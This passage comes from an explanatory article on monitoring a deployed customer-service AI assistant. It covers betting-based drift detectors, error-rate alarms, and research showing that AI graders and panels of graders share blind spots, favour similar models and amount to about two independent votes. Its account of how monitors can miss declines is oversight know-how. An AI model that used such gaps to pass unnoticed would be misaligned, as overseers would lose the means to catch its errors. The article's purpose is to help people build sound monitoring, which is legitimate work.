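After *n* items the gambler has put in *n* dollars, and in a fair game the expected total is at most *n*. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 182,500, the gambler must have put in at least 182,500 dollars on average, so the average run length is at least 182,500 items. This guarantee requires no simulation of the unchanged system. But with restarts, a threshold of 20 gives a weaker guarantee than it did without them. It ensures only an average of at least 20 items between false alarms, which is less than an hour of the retailer's traffic.

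To keep the lifetime bound, the initial stakes have to add up to $1 in total. Farran stakes 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) on item *t*, so the stakes are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. By the end of a year they are tiny. These are approximate delays with *b* = 2 for the rise to 30% and *b* = 0.5 for the rise to 15%:

| When the decline starts | New failure rate | One false alarm a year on average | 5% lifetime bound |
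|---|---|---|---|
| After a day | 30% | 80 | 100 |
| After a year | 30% | 80 | 180 |
| After a day | 15% | 1,000 | 1,270 |
| After a year | 15% | 1,000 | 2,240 |

The table counts only the stake placed when the decline starts. Stakes placed just before and after also help detect it, so the real delays should be somewhat shorter. For most customer-service teams, one false alarm a year is probably better than waiting twice as long for a real alarm.

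Farran's own detector, which checks whether a model's stated probabilities still match the outcomes, uses the lifetime bound. It raised a false alarm on 3.8% of the simulated streams and took 77 items to catch the abrupt change, compared with 27 for ADWIN. But ADWIN has no lifetime guarantee, and 2,500 unchanged items are too few to show how it would behave over a year.

### Turning text into something to bet on

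So far each item has been a pass or a fail. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same betting game to raw text and images, where nobody knows in advance what will change.

Their detector uses what they call a witness function to give each text a score between 0 and 1. The scores should be higher after the change than before. The function could be the answer to a yes/no question, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambiance. For each new text, the detector multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × (new score − calibration average), where the calibration average is the average score of 30 texts from before monitoring began.

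Of their reviews, 52% mentioned ambiance before the change and 88% did afterwards. If the calibration average is 0.52, a review that mentions ambiance multiplies the money by 1.24 and one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.74. With a threshold of 300, a detector that used this question from the start would need about 37 reviews after the change to raise an alarm.

The harder part is finding the question. For every new item, the detector does the following:

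1. It converts the past texts into embeddings, lists of numbers (384 per text here) that represent meaning.
2. It tries each way of splitting the past into "before" and "after" and picks the split with the largest difference between the average embeddings, giving less weight to splits with few texts on one side.
3. It trains a simple classifier to tell the "before" texts from the "after" texts.
4. It uses the classifier to score the next text, and places the bet.

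If nothing has changed, the split is arbitrary and the classifier learns noise, so its bets should win nothing on average. This holds only if the detector chooses the classifier before processing the next text and never trains it on the calibration set. A classifier that had memorised the 30 calibration texts as "before" would give them low scores, so almost any new text would count as a win even if nothing had changed.

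A second version replaces the embeddings with yes/no questions written by the language model GPT-4.1 mini. The model lists key phrases from each text, and ordinary software groups the phrases into 25 topics and finds the topics whose frequency has changed most. The model then turns these topics into questions and answers them for each text separately. A third version uses 32 features that a small neural network extracts from the embeddings. Zhou and colleagues also ran an ensemble that averages the money from the embedding and question versions, which is still a fair game because both versions are fair.

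### Reviews, birds and doctors' notes

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran fixed monitors that also used restarts but always measured the same quantity. One measured each item's distance from the centre of the calibration data. Another measured similarity to a written description of the true change, and a third measured similarity to a description of something unrelated.

| Stream | Change | Fastest detectors |
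|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance, 52% to 88% | Questions, then ensemble |
| Seabird photos | Yellow bills, 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then questions |
| Seabird photos | White crowns, 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then questions |
| Clinical notes | An update to the AI that drafts them | Ensemble and embeddings |

At the same target run length, the adaptive detectors were generally faster than the fixed ones, except on the yellow bills, where the monitor with a description of the true change was about as fast as the embedding version. On the reviews, the monitor with a description of the ambiance change was surprisingly slow. Knowing what will change doesn't help much if the description translates badly into embeddings. The question version was only slightly slower on the reviews than a monitor that used the true difference between old and new reviews, which no real team would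 have.

These changes were easy to detect in some ways. The shares moved by 36 to 65 percentage points, and the review and bird streams changed after only 50 items. The experiments didn't include a chart of a grader's scores, the monitor most companies already have, so they don't show which method would detect a harmful change first. The question version is fairly expensive, at a median of $2.26 per review stream and $13.59 per stream of clinical notes.

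The evidence on false alarms is good for short runs. The versions without a language model met their target run lengths on 100 unchanged streams for the reviews and 100 for each of the two bird experiments. Zhou and colleagues didn't run the question version on unchanged streams, but they argue that the guarantee still holds because the language model only chooses what to measure. In separate simulations, 30 calibration items were enough for average run lengths of up to 10,000 items.

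For the retailer, 10,000 items is 20 days. The mathematical guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit, so a small set could cause false alarms over a year. Suppose the detector keeps using the ambiance question, and by bad luck only 13 of the 30 calibration reviews mention ambiance instead of the expected 15 or 16. The game is then slightly unfair, and the money tends to grow by about 1.3% per review even when nothing has changed. It would reach a threshold of 182,500 after roughly 1,000 reviews, or two days of the retailer's traffic. About one calibration set in five is at least this unlucky. The average run length could still look fine, because lucky calibration sets produce very long runs. The detector also retrains constantly, which may stop one bad comparison from persisting. Even so, the retailer has plenty of old conversations and would be wise to calibrate on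 1,000 of them.

The language model that answers the questions can change too, and Zhou and colleagues note that a provider may silently switch versions or hardware. If the retailer stored the calibration answers in March and the model starts answering more generously in June, the alarm will sound even though the conversations are the same. The method also treats ordinary cycles as changes, because it assumes that all items before the change come from the same distribution. A retailer whose weekend customers ask different questions could get an alarm every Saturday.

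### What changed inputs mean for quality

A detector of this kind could flag the faulty kettles from the first example within hours, even though the assistant had not got worse. The question version might even produce "Does the customer mention a broken kettle?"

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) has real examples of this, from models that make predictions from tables of data. On four datasets, including hospital readmissions and credit defaults, five standard detectors easily told the new inputs from the old, with an AUC of at least 0.9. Yet the drop in accuracy stayed below the paper's threshold for harm of 4.84 percentage points. That threshold is fairly generous, since a retailer would care about a four-point drop, but the results still show that a very obvious shift in inputs can come with little or no loss of accuracy.

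An improvement can also trigger an alarm. The clinical notes came from the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, where the vendor updated its AI scribe on 25 February 2026. The detectors monitored clinicians' edits to each draft. In one stream, the share of notes from which clinicians removed unnecessary or redundant content fell from 91% to 68%, and many rheumatologists said the notes had improved.

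A less favorable change appeared in another stream from the same data, where edits that corrected inaccurate information, such as medication orders, rose from 54% to 74%. The drafts may have become less accurate in some respects, or clinicians with less to delete may have paid more attention to errors. But on a different question, whether the draft had missing or incorrect treatment details, the rate fell from 59% to 43%. The detector picks questions because their answers changed, so some of these differences are probably larger than the real ones. Zhou and colleagues say that an expert still has to interpret the results.

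Quality can also fall while the inputs stay the same, such as when a provider ships a bad update. Feeding the assistant's replies to the detector helps if the update changes their style or subject. It helps much less if the assistant starts telling customers that they have 30 days to return a kettle when they have 14, because the wrong reply looks almost identical to the correct one.

To raise an alarm only for harmful changes, a monitor has to track errors directly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues for this and gives a test that can be checked continuously. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds on it with an alarm that sounds when a cautious low estimate of the average error since launch exceeds a cautious high estimate of the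 baseline error by more than a chosen tolerance. These estimates can include wide margins. With 500 labelled baseline items, a standard formula puts the high estimate about six percentage points above the measured error rate.

Averaging since launch also makes late declines hard to see. Suppose the failure rate is 10% for 100 days and then doubles to 20%. With a tolerance of five points, the average since launch takes another 100 days to reach the 15% limit, even if the retailer measures every failure perfectly. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents a method that looks for a change at an unknown date, with an expected detection delay that depends on how much the error rises.

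A customer-service team could reasonably run both kinds of monitor. It could use an alarm on the text to choose which conversations to read, and treat an alarm on the failure rate as a reason to act, for example by switching to a fallback or suspending a feature, both of which Xie lists. But the failure-rate monitor depends on data about which answers failed, and for most conversations the team has only the grader's verdict.

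## Graders that make the same mistakes as the system they score

Suppose the retailer's assistant gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000 conversations, and an update raises this to 150. A grader that misses a random 10% of errors reports 90 before the update and 135 after it, so the team sees the decline. Another grader misses 60 of the original 100 errors because they fall in its blind spot, a class of errors it regularly passes as correct. It reports 40 errors before the update, and if all 50 new errors also fall in the blind spot, it still reports 40 afterwards.

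The table adds two more graders for comparison. For simplicity, none of the four ever fails a correct answer.

| Errors missed before the update | New errors missed | Accuracy before the update | Errors reported before | Errors reported after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 10% | 99% | 90 | 135 |
| 60%, at random | 60% | 94% | 40 | 60 |
| 60%, in a blind spot | all | 94% | 40 | 40 |
| 10%, in a blind spot | all | 99% | 90 | 90 |

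The grader in the bottom row is right 99% of the time before the update but misses the decline completely, while the grader that misses a random 60% of errors shows errors rising by half. The rise in reported errors equals the number of new errors times the share of them that the grader catches. A grader's average accuracy on the old answers is a poor guide to that share.

Random misses make a decline harder to see, but more data makes up for them. To have the same chance of detecting this decline, the grader that misses a random 60% of errors needs about 2.4 times as many conversations as the one that misses 10%. If a grader's blind spot covers all the new errors, neither more data nor a better alarm rule will reveal the decline. The chart can even improve while the assistant gets worse. If an update fixes 20 errors that the grader used to catch and adds 40 that it misses, the true number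 of errors rises from 100 to 120 while the reported number falls from 40 to 20.

A grader's blind spot becomes dangerous when the assistant tends to make the errors that the grader passes. Suppose the assistant and the grader both learned, from similar web pages, that shops usually accept returns for 30 days. If the assistant tells a customer this when the retailer's limit is 14 days, a grader that hasn't received the retailer's policy will probably miss the error. Error correlation is the tendency of two models to be wrong on the same items more often than chance predicts.

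### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often both picked the same wrong option. Including questions that either model got right would have made any two good models look alike, because both are usually right.

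When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices would agree 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared characteristic adds to the agreement, with the others held fixed. These are percentage points, and the bottom row adds up their published coefficients:

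| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On HELM, two accurate models from different developers share more of their errors than two average models from the same developer. Models sold under different company names can also choose the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

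Some of this agreement may have an innocent explanation. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and accurate models may prefer those. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share an error.

The share of the assistant's errors that a grader misses depends on how often the grader is wrong on the same questions, as well as on the agreement rate. A grader that relies on its own answer passes a wrong answer only when it has picked the same option. Suppose it is wrong on half of the questions that the assistant gets wrong. If the two agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the grader misses 30% of the assistant's errors, and if they agree on 33%, it misses 17%. When Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each developer as the answer key for the others, each one overstated the accuracy of weaker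 models, often most for those from its own developer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

### CAPA and the preference for similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes account of how confident the models are. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

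CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each picked one at random according to its own probabilities. For each question, you multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. You then average the results over all the questions. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and the other gives them 51% and 49%, the agreement is about 0.5, even though their top choices differ.

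The chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If *a* and *b* are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has *k* options, it is

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) / (*k* − 1).

For example, two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, always with full confidence. Both are right on 74 questions and both are wrong on 14, and they give the same wrong answer on 10 of those 14, so they agree on 84 questions in all. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.65, so CAPA is (0.84 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.54. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

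Goel and colleagues tested whether graders favour models similar to themselves. They had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each of nine graders. The graders then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

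Across all the models, the more similar a model was to a grader, the larger the share of its answers the grader passed. More accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to be more alike, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. This lowered the correlation from an average of 0.84 to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader, but it remained statistically significant for all nine graders. The result doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks, because nobody can yet make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

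They also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar errors. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. These were open models from 2024 or earlier, but newer evidence on the strongest commercial models, described below, suggests the same trend.

The overlap can still be small for a particular pair. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. This figure is much lower than Kim and colleagues' 60% partly because it is a share of all these questions, including those Llama got right. This result suggests that a team should measure the overlap for its own assistant and grader, since a published average may be far off for that pair.

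### Shared errors and self-preference

Many researchers have also found that models favour their own writing. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) gives a short history, including a 2024 result by Panickssery and colleagues that leading models recognise and prefer their own outputs, and that the preference is stronger when they recognise them better.

A grader's preference for its own answers can be justified, because a strong model's answers are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to separate justified preference from harmful preference, in which a grader prefers its own wrong answer. Much of the preference among stronger models matched a real difference in quality. Harmful preference persisted mainly on questions that the grader answered badly. Stronger models made fewer errors, but when they were wrong, they were more likely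 to prefer their own answer. Having the grader reason at length before its verdict reduced harmful preference.

Even harmful self-preference may have little to do with a grader recognising its own output, because a grader that can't solve a problem will also misjudge other models' answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore used models of matching ability as a baseline. This removed an average of 98.76% of the measured self-preference on MATH500, a set of maths problems, but seven of 11 models still showed a clear self-preference on MMLU, the knowledge test.

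*Hard2Verify* (2025) raises a similar doubt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at spotting errors in its own maths answers than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so Gemini's errors may simply have been hard to find. All three models found it easiest to catch errors from Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. If the retailer upgrades its assistant and keeps the same grader, the remaining errors may be harder to catch, in which case the score would rise by more than it should.

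A grader's bias toward the assistant's style adds roughly the same amount to the score every week, so a decline still shows. If an update changes that style, the score may move even when the answers are equally good. But an error that the grader shares with the assistant hides the decline. To tell the two apart, the retailer can have someone reword a reply that the grader wrongly passed, keeping its claims the same. If "you have 30 days to return it" passes in every wording, style is probably not the reason.

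### The same mistakes from a different kind of grader

A grader with a different design from the system it scores might make different mistakes. One example is a decision model, which reads an answer and a rubric and returns a probability for each permitted verdict, without writing any text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five graded 5,003 items with human labels, such as essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. The main tests ran in September 2026, with Decider added in October.

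Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of items, 84 in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Graders that are all a little too strict would often agree by chance, so the researchers calculated an expected rate from how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct label. The expected rate was 50.3%. For the Decider's most confident errors, the language models repeated the wrong answer in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three vendors also repeated most of both sets of errors.

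Some of these may not be errors. Several people had rated 72 of Jev's 84 items, and they disagreed on 62 of those, so the language models may have agreed with Jev on questions with no clear answer. Essays by English learners were an exception. There, the language models were wrong on all 36 verdicts about the Decider's most confident errors, but they repeated its exact mark no more often than expected, and 20 of their marks were further below the human mark than the Decider's was.

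The designs also differ more than the training does. The Decider is a modified version of the language model Qwen3.8-27B. Its published training code labels some examples with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as one of the three graders. TypeSafe doesn't disclose Jev's training data.

These shared errors limit how much accuracy a team gains by combining the two kinds of grader. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated how accurate grading would be if Jev graded everything and passed only its uncertain cases to one of the three language models. Even with the best possible cut-off, this was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single grader. It would save money, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much as Jev.

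### A grader from another developer

The usual advice is to choose a grader from a different developer, as the retailer has done. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, supports this advice. Models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. When judging answers from other families, more capable models accepted slightly fewer wrong ones. But even across families, models accepted more of each other's errors when their solutions were more similar.

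Among the strongest models, the developer may make hardly any difference. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had graders choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. On 400 pairs, the average correlations between graders' errors were:

| Two graders | Error correlation |
|---|---|
| Leading models from different developers | 0.42 |
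| Two Gemini models | 0.40 |
| A leading model and a small open one | 0.07 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would be. Their error rate was about 8%, so when one was wrong, another was wrong too about 60% of the time. Adjusting for item difficulty, measured by the small models' errors, hardly changed the correlation between leading models on these pairs.

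This evidence is indirect, because it compares two graders' errors with each other and doesn't show how often a grader passes a wrong answer from another model. But it suggests that using a grader from a different developer gives the retailer little protection if its assistant and grader are both leading models. A vote among several graders has the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine graders were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, while independent errors would have produced almost no such overlap.

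The small open models share few errors with the leading ones, but they were right only 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A grader that is right 66% of the time on passes and failures alike would need about 20 times as many conversations as a perfect grader to detect a rise in the assistant's failure rate from 10% to 15%. Its scores might still be worth tracking on a second chart, since they could reveal a decline that the main grader misses completely.

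### Source material and reference answers

A grader can avoid some errors if it receives the right information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A grader that received only the reply passed it all three times, but failed it when it also received the passages.

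On a larger set of claims, Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items that a grader fails and the share of sound items that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. Three graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Access to the source improved scores far more than the choice of grader did, even though the most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Giving graders only the relevant tenth of the source produced almost the full benefit.

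The retailer should therefore include its refund policy in the grader's prompt. This removes errors that come from the two models' general knowledge, but it can introduce a new one. If the limit changes from 30 days to 14 and the help page still lists 30, the assistant and the grader will both rely on the outdated page.

Reference answers, which people write or check in advance, are useful for a fixed test set when each question has one right answer. They are less useful when a question has many good answers. For news summaries, giving the grader a correct reference summary along with the article removed 82% of the precision it had gained from the article, apparently because a summary can differ from the reference without being wrong. Live traffic also has no reference answers written in advance.

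A grader may also disregard the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and tested whether 13 graders still marked answers by the reference they were given. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the level of guessing. The usual error was rejecting an answer that matched the reference. The problem almost disappeared when the new reference matched the answer the grader would have given.

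Results from Lee and colleagues suggest that this limitation is much smaller in models that reason before answering, though the researchers call it fundamental. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every set of questions. A version of Qwen-3-30B with reasoning lost 14 points on the science questions, while the version without it lost 49. The retailer can test its grader in the same way, by putting an unusual return period in the policy and checking whether the grader applies it.

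### Checks that run as code

A program that checks whether the database records a refund, or counts the days since delivery, is not trained on web text, so there is no reason to expect it to share the assistant's mistakes. It also gives the same result every time. Code is therefore the best protection against shared errors wherever a program can test for the right outcome.

Programs can test only some of what matters. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, language models were relatively good at checking sudoku, logic puzzles and maths, where a solution is often easier to check than to find. They gained much less on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Code can check some of the same puzzles well, but it can't check a factual answer unless someone has stored the correct one. A database check would also pass a conversation in which the assistant issued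 the right refund but gave the customer the wrong reason.

Checks written in code have their own flaws, which come from the people who write them. The CORE-Bench check that rejected a rounded answer, for example, was wrong in the same way every time. If the retailer has a language model write its checks, that model may also write the 30-day limit into them.

### Planting errors to measure the miss rate

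The retailer can measure how often its grader misses errors by planting some. It takes replies that people have confirmed as correct, changes one fact in each (14 days becomes 30, or a £40 refund becomes £45), and sends them to the grader among ordinary replies. The share of altered replies that the grader passes is its miss rate for that kind of error. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines edits that should change the verdict with harmless ones, such as a new layout or a paraphrase. The harmless edits are necessary because a grader that fails every reply would also catch every planted error.

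*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B as a grader on 493 pairs of replies. A small language model wrote each pair, with one reply meant to satisfy a rubric and the other to violate it. The grader judged both replies correctly in only 37.7% of the pairs. It gave both the same verdict in 39.6% and got both wrong in the rest. Qwen2.5-7B is a weak grader by current standards, and some pairs may have been unclear even though the researchers inspected them by hand.

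An edited reply can also show signs of the edit, such as saying 30 days in one sentence and 14 in the next. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) avoids this by leaving the answer as it is and changing the source. A language model picks one fact the answer depends on and rewrites every passage in the source that mentions it, so that a correct answer becomes wrong. For the retailer, this means changing 14 days to 10 in the policy given to the grader and grading the original replies again.

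Planted errors show a grader's miss rate only for errors that someone thought to plant. A language model that has learned the wrong return period won't plant it as an error, so the test is most likely to omit errors that all models share. *MAWILE* (2026) repeats its tests with two different models planting the errors, which shows whether the result depends on the choice of model but doesn't help with a mistake that both would make. Errors copied from real complaints are better because customers noticed them without a model's help.

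The retailer also needs enough planted errors of each kind. If the grader misses 20 of 100, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 13% to 29%. If it misses none of 30, the rate could still be as high as 10%. A test run before an update shows only how the grader handles the old kinds of error. In the example at the start of this section, the blind-spot grader's miss rate rises from 60% to 73% because the assistant has changed, although the grader is the same.

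To find errors that nobody expected, people have to read some of the replies that the grader passed. In that example, 60 of the 960 passed replies are wrong before the update and 110 of 960 after it. Someone who reads 100 passed replies from each period would find about six errors before the update and 11 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The retailer would need to read about 460 from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, unless it uses a method that needs fewer human labels.

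## Nine graders that amount to two independent votes

The retailer could have several graders score each reply and take a majority vote, instead of reading hundreds more replies. Researchers call this group a panel. If three graders each miss a tenth of the errors, the vote catches nearly all the errors when the graders miss different ones, but no more than one grader would when they all miss the same ones.

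### Why a majority can beat its members

Condorcet published the first theorem on majority voting in 1785. The theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, concerns a choice between two options and assumes that the voters are competent and independent. In the simplest version, each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. The majority's accuracy then rises toward 100% as the group grows.

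Suppose three independent graders are each right 80% of the time. All three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such graders, the majority is right 98% of the time. But if the nine always make the same mistakes, their majority is right only 80% of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated". They prove a theorem with weaker assumptions, under which large crowds make mistakes but still do better than small groups. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, they also argue that competence and independence are in tension. For example, giving all the retailer's graders the same refund policy makes them more accurate but less independent.

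### Nine models and 100 human labels per item

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026), Guneet Kohli of Apple measured how far the graders on a real panel were from being independent. The panel had nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

Each model labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, an item is a pair of sentences, and the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the answer is "neither" if the first is "A man is playing a guitar" and the second is "The man is a professional musician". In AlphaNLI, the model chooses which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations. An earlier project had collected 100 human labels for every item, and Kohli treated the most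 common label as correct. Kohli also used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two replies.

| Dataset | Panel's majority vote | Best single grader | Prediction for independent errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

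For the MNLI prediction, Kohli measured each grader's error rates separately on items with low, medium and high human disagreement, then simulated nine graders with the same error rates but independent errors. The individual graders were right 67.5% of the time on average. The predicted 94% is much higher partly because wrong votes can split between two wrong labels, so four correct votes out of nine can win.

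On MNLI, all nine graders chose the same label for 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous panel would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

### How to count effective votes

To calculate the last column of the table, Kohli recorded each grader's errors as 1 and its correct answers as 0, then calculated the correlation between every pair of graders. On MNLI, the average was 0.391. The highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

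Suppose there are *k* graders, each grader's errors have variance *v*, and every pair has correlation *r*. The sum of their errors on an item has variance *kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)*rv*, where the second term comes from the pairs. The share of graders that are wrong is this sum divided by *k*, so you divide the variance by *k*²:

*v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

For *m* independent graders, the variance of that share is *v*/*m*. If you set the two equal and solve for *m*, you get the effective number of votes:

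*m* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Nine graders with a correlation of 0.391 amount to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18 independent votes. The formula comes from survey research, where you learn less from interviewing ten members of one family than from interviewing ten strangers.

As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, about 2.6 here, so even a thousand graders with the same average correlation would amount to fewer than three independent ones. Panels of five averaged 1.96 effective votes, so going from five graders to nine added only 0.22.

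The effective number of votes measures how redundant a panel's graders are, not how accurate the panel is. Hossain and colleagues found that a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had only 1.41 effective votes, but its majority vote was right on 93.3% of 400 RewardBench pairs. A panel of 11 leading and small models had 3.83 effective votes and was right on 91.5%.

### Ambiguous items

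Some of the shared errors on MNLI may be reasonable minority opinions. A third of the items came from those that people disagreed on most, and that third included 36 of the 51 items that all nine graders got wrong. On 22 of the 51, no label was chosen by even half the people.

Ambiguity can't be the main reason for the low count, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. RewardBench, whose correct answers don't come from a poll, had the lowest count of the four datasets.

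Ambiguity is a bigger problem for the predicted 94%. If people split almost evenly between two labels, even independent graders may not reliably pick the one that got slightly more votes. Kohli's simulation averages such items with easier ones in the same difficulty group, which probably makes its prediction too high. When Kohli used ten groups instead of three, difficulty explained 13.5% of the gap on MNLI, up from 6.8%. So the 22-point gap between the panel and the prediction probably overstates how much the shared errors reduce accuracy.

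### Human panels and newer models

People share errors too. When Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item, they amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. By the same formula, nine people would have between 3.9 and 5.5, about twice as many as the nine models. These figures are optimistic for a real team, because randomly drawn labels resemble each other only when the item itself leads people to the same answer, while nine colleagues with the same training might share more mistakes.

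Several of Kohli's models were old by 2026, but newer ones are no more independent. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models, most much newer, on samples from the same three datasets. It found 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine models had.

Li and colleagues also point out that the count depends on what the panel is meant to estimate. For teams that want to know how people would split on an item, such as 60% for one label and 40% for another, they calculated how many randomly chosen people would estimate that split as accurately as the 32 models did. On MNLI, one person's label has an average squared error of 0.454, and *m* people's labels together have an error of 0.454/*m*. The models' error was 0.197, so they were worth 0.454 / 0.197 = 2.3 people. They were worth 3.75 people on SNLI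 and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. A different measure, based on how varied the models' errors are, gave between 4.2 and 6.5. For a pass-or-fail chart like the retailer's, the relevant count is the figure of about two.

In Kohli's tests, rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness left the number of independent votes almost the same. Asking the graders to reason step by step reduced that number to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

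### A panel or its best member

The best single grader matched or beat the panel on all four datasets, but a team needs human labels to find out which grader is best. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench. On MNLI, a grader picked at random would have done 4.5 points worse on average than the panel.

Earlier results were more favourable to panels. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, combined three inexpensive models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Kohli describes their work as comparing panels with the average grader, but their tables list each grader separately. These scores measure agreement with people beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement:

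| Question set | Panel | Best panel member | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.763 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.627 |
| TriviaQA | 0.906 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.841 |
| HotpotQA | 0.867 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.830 |

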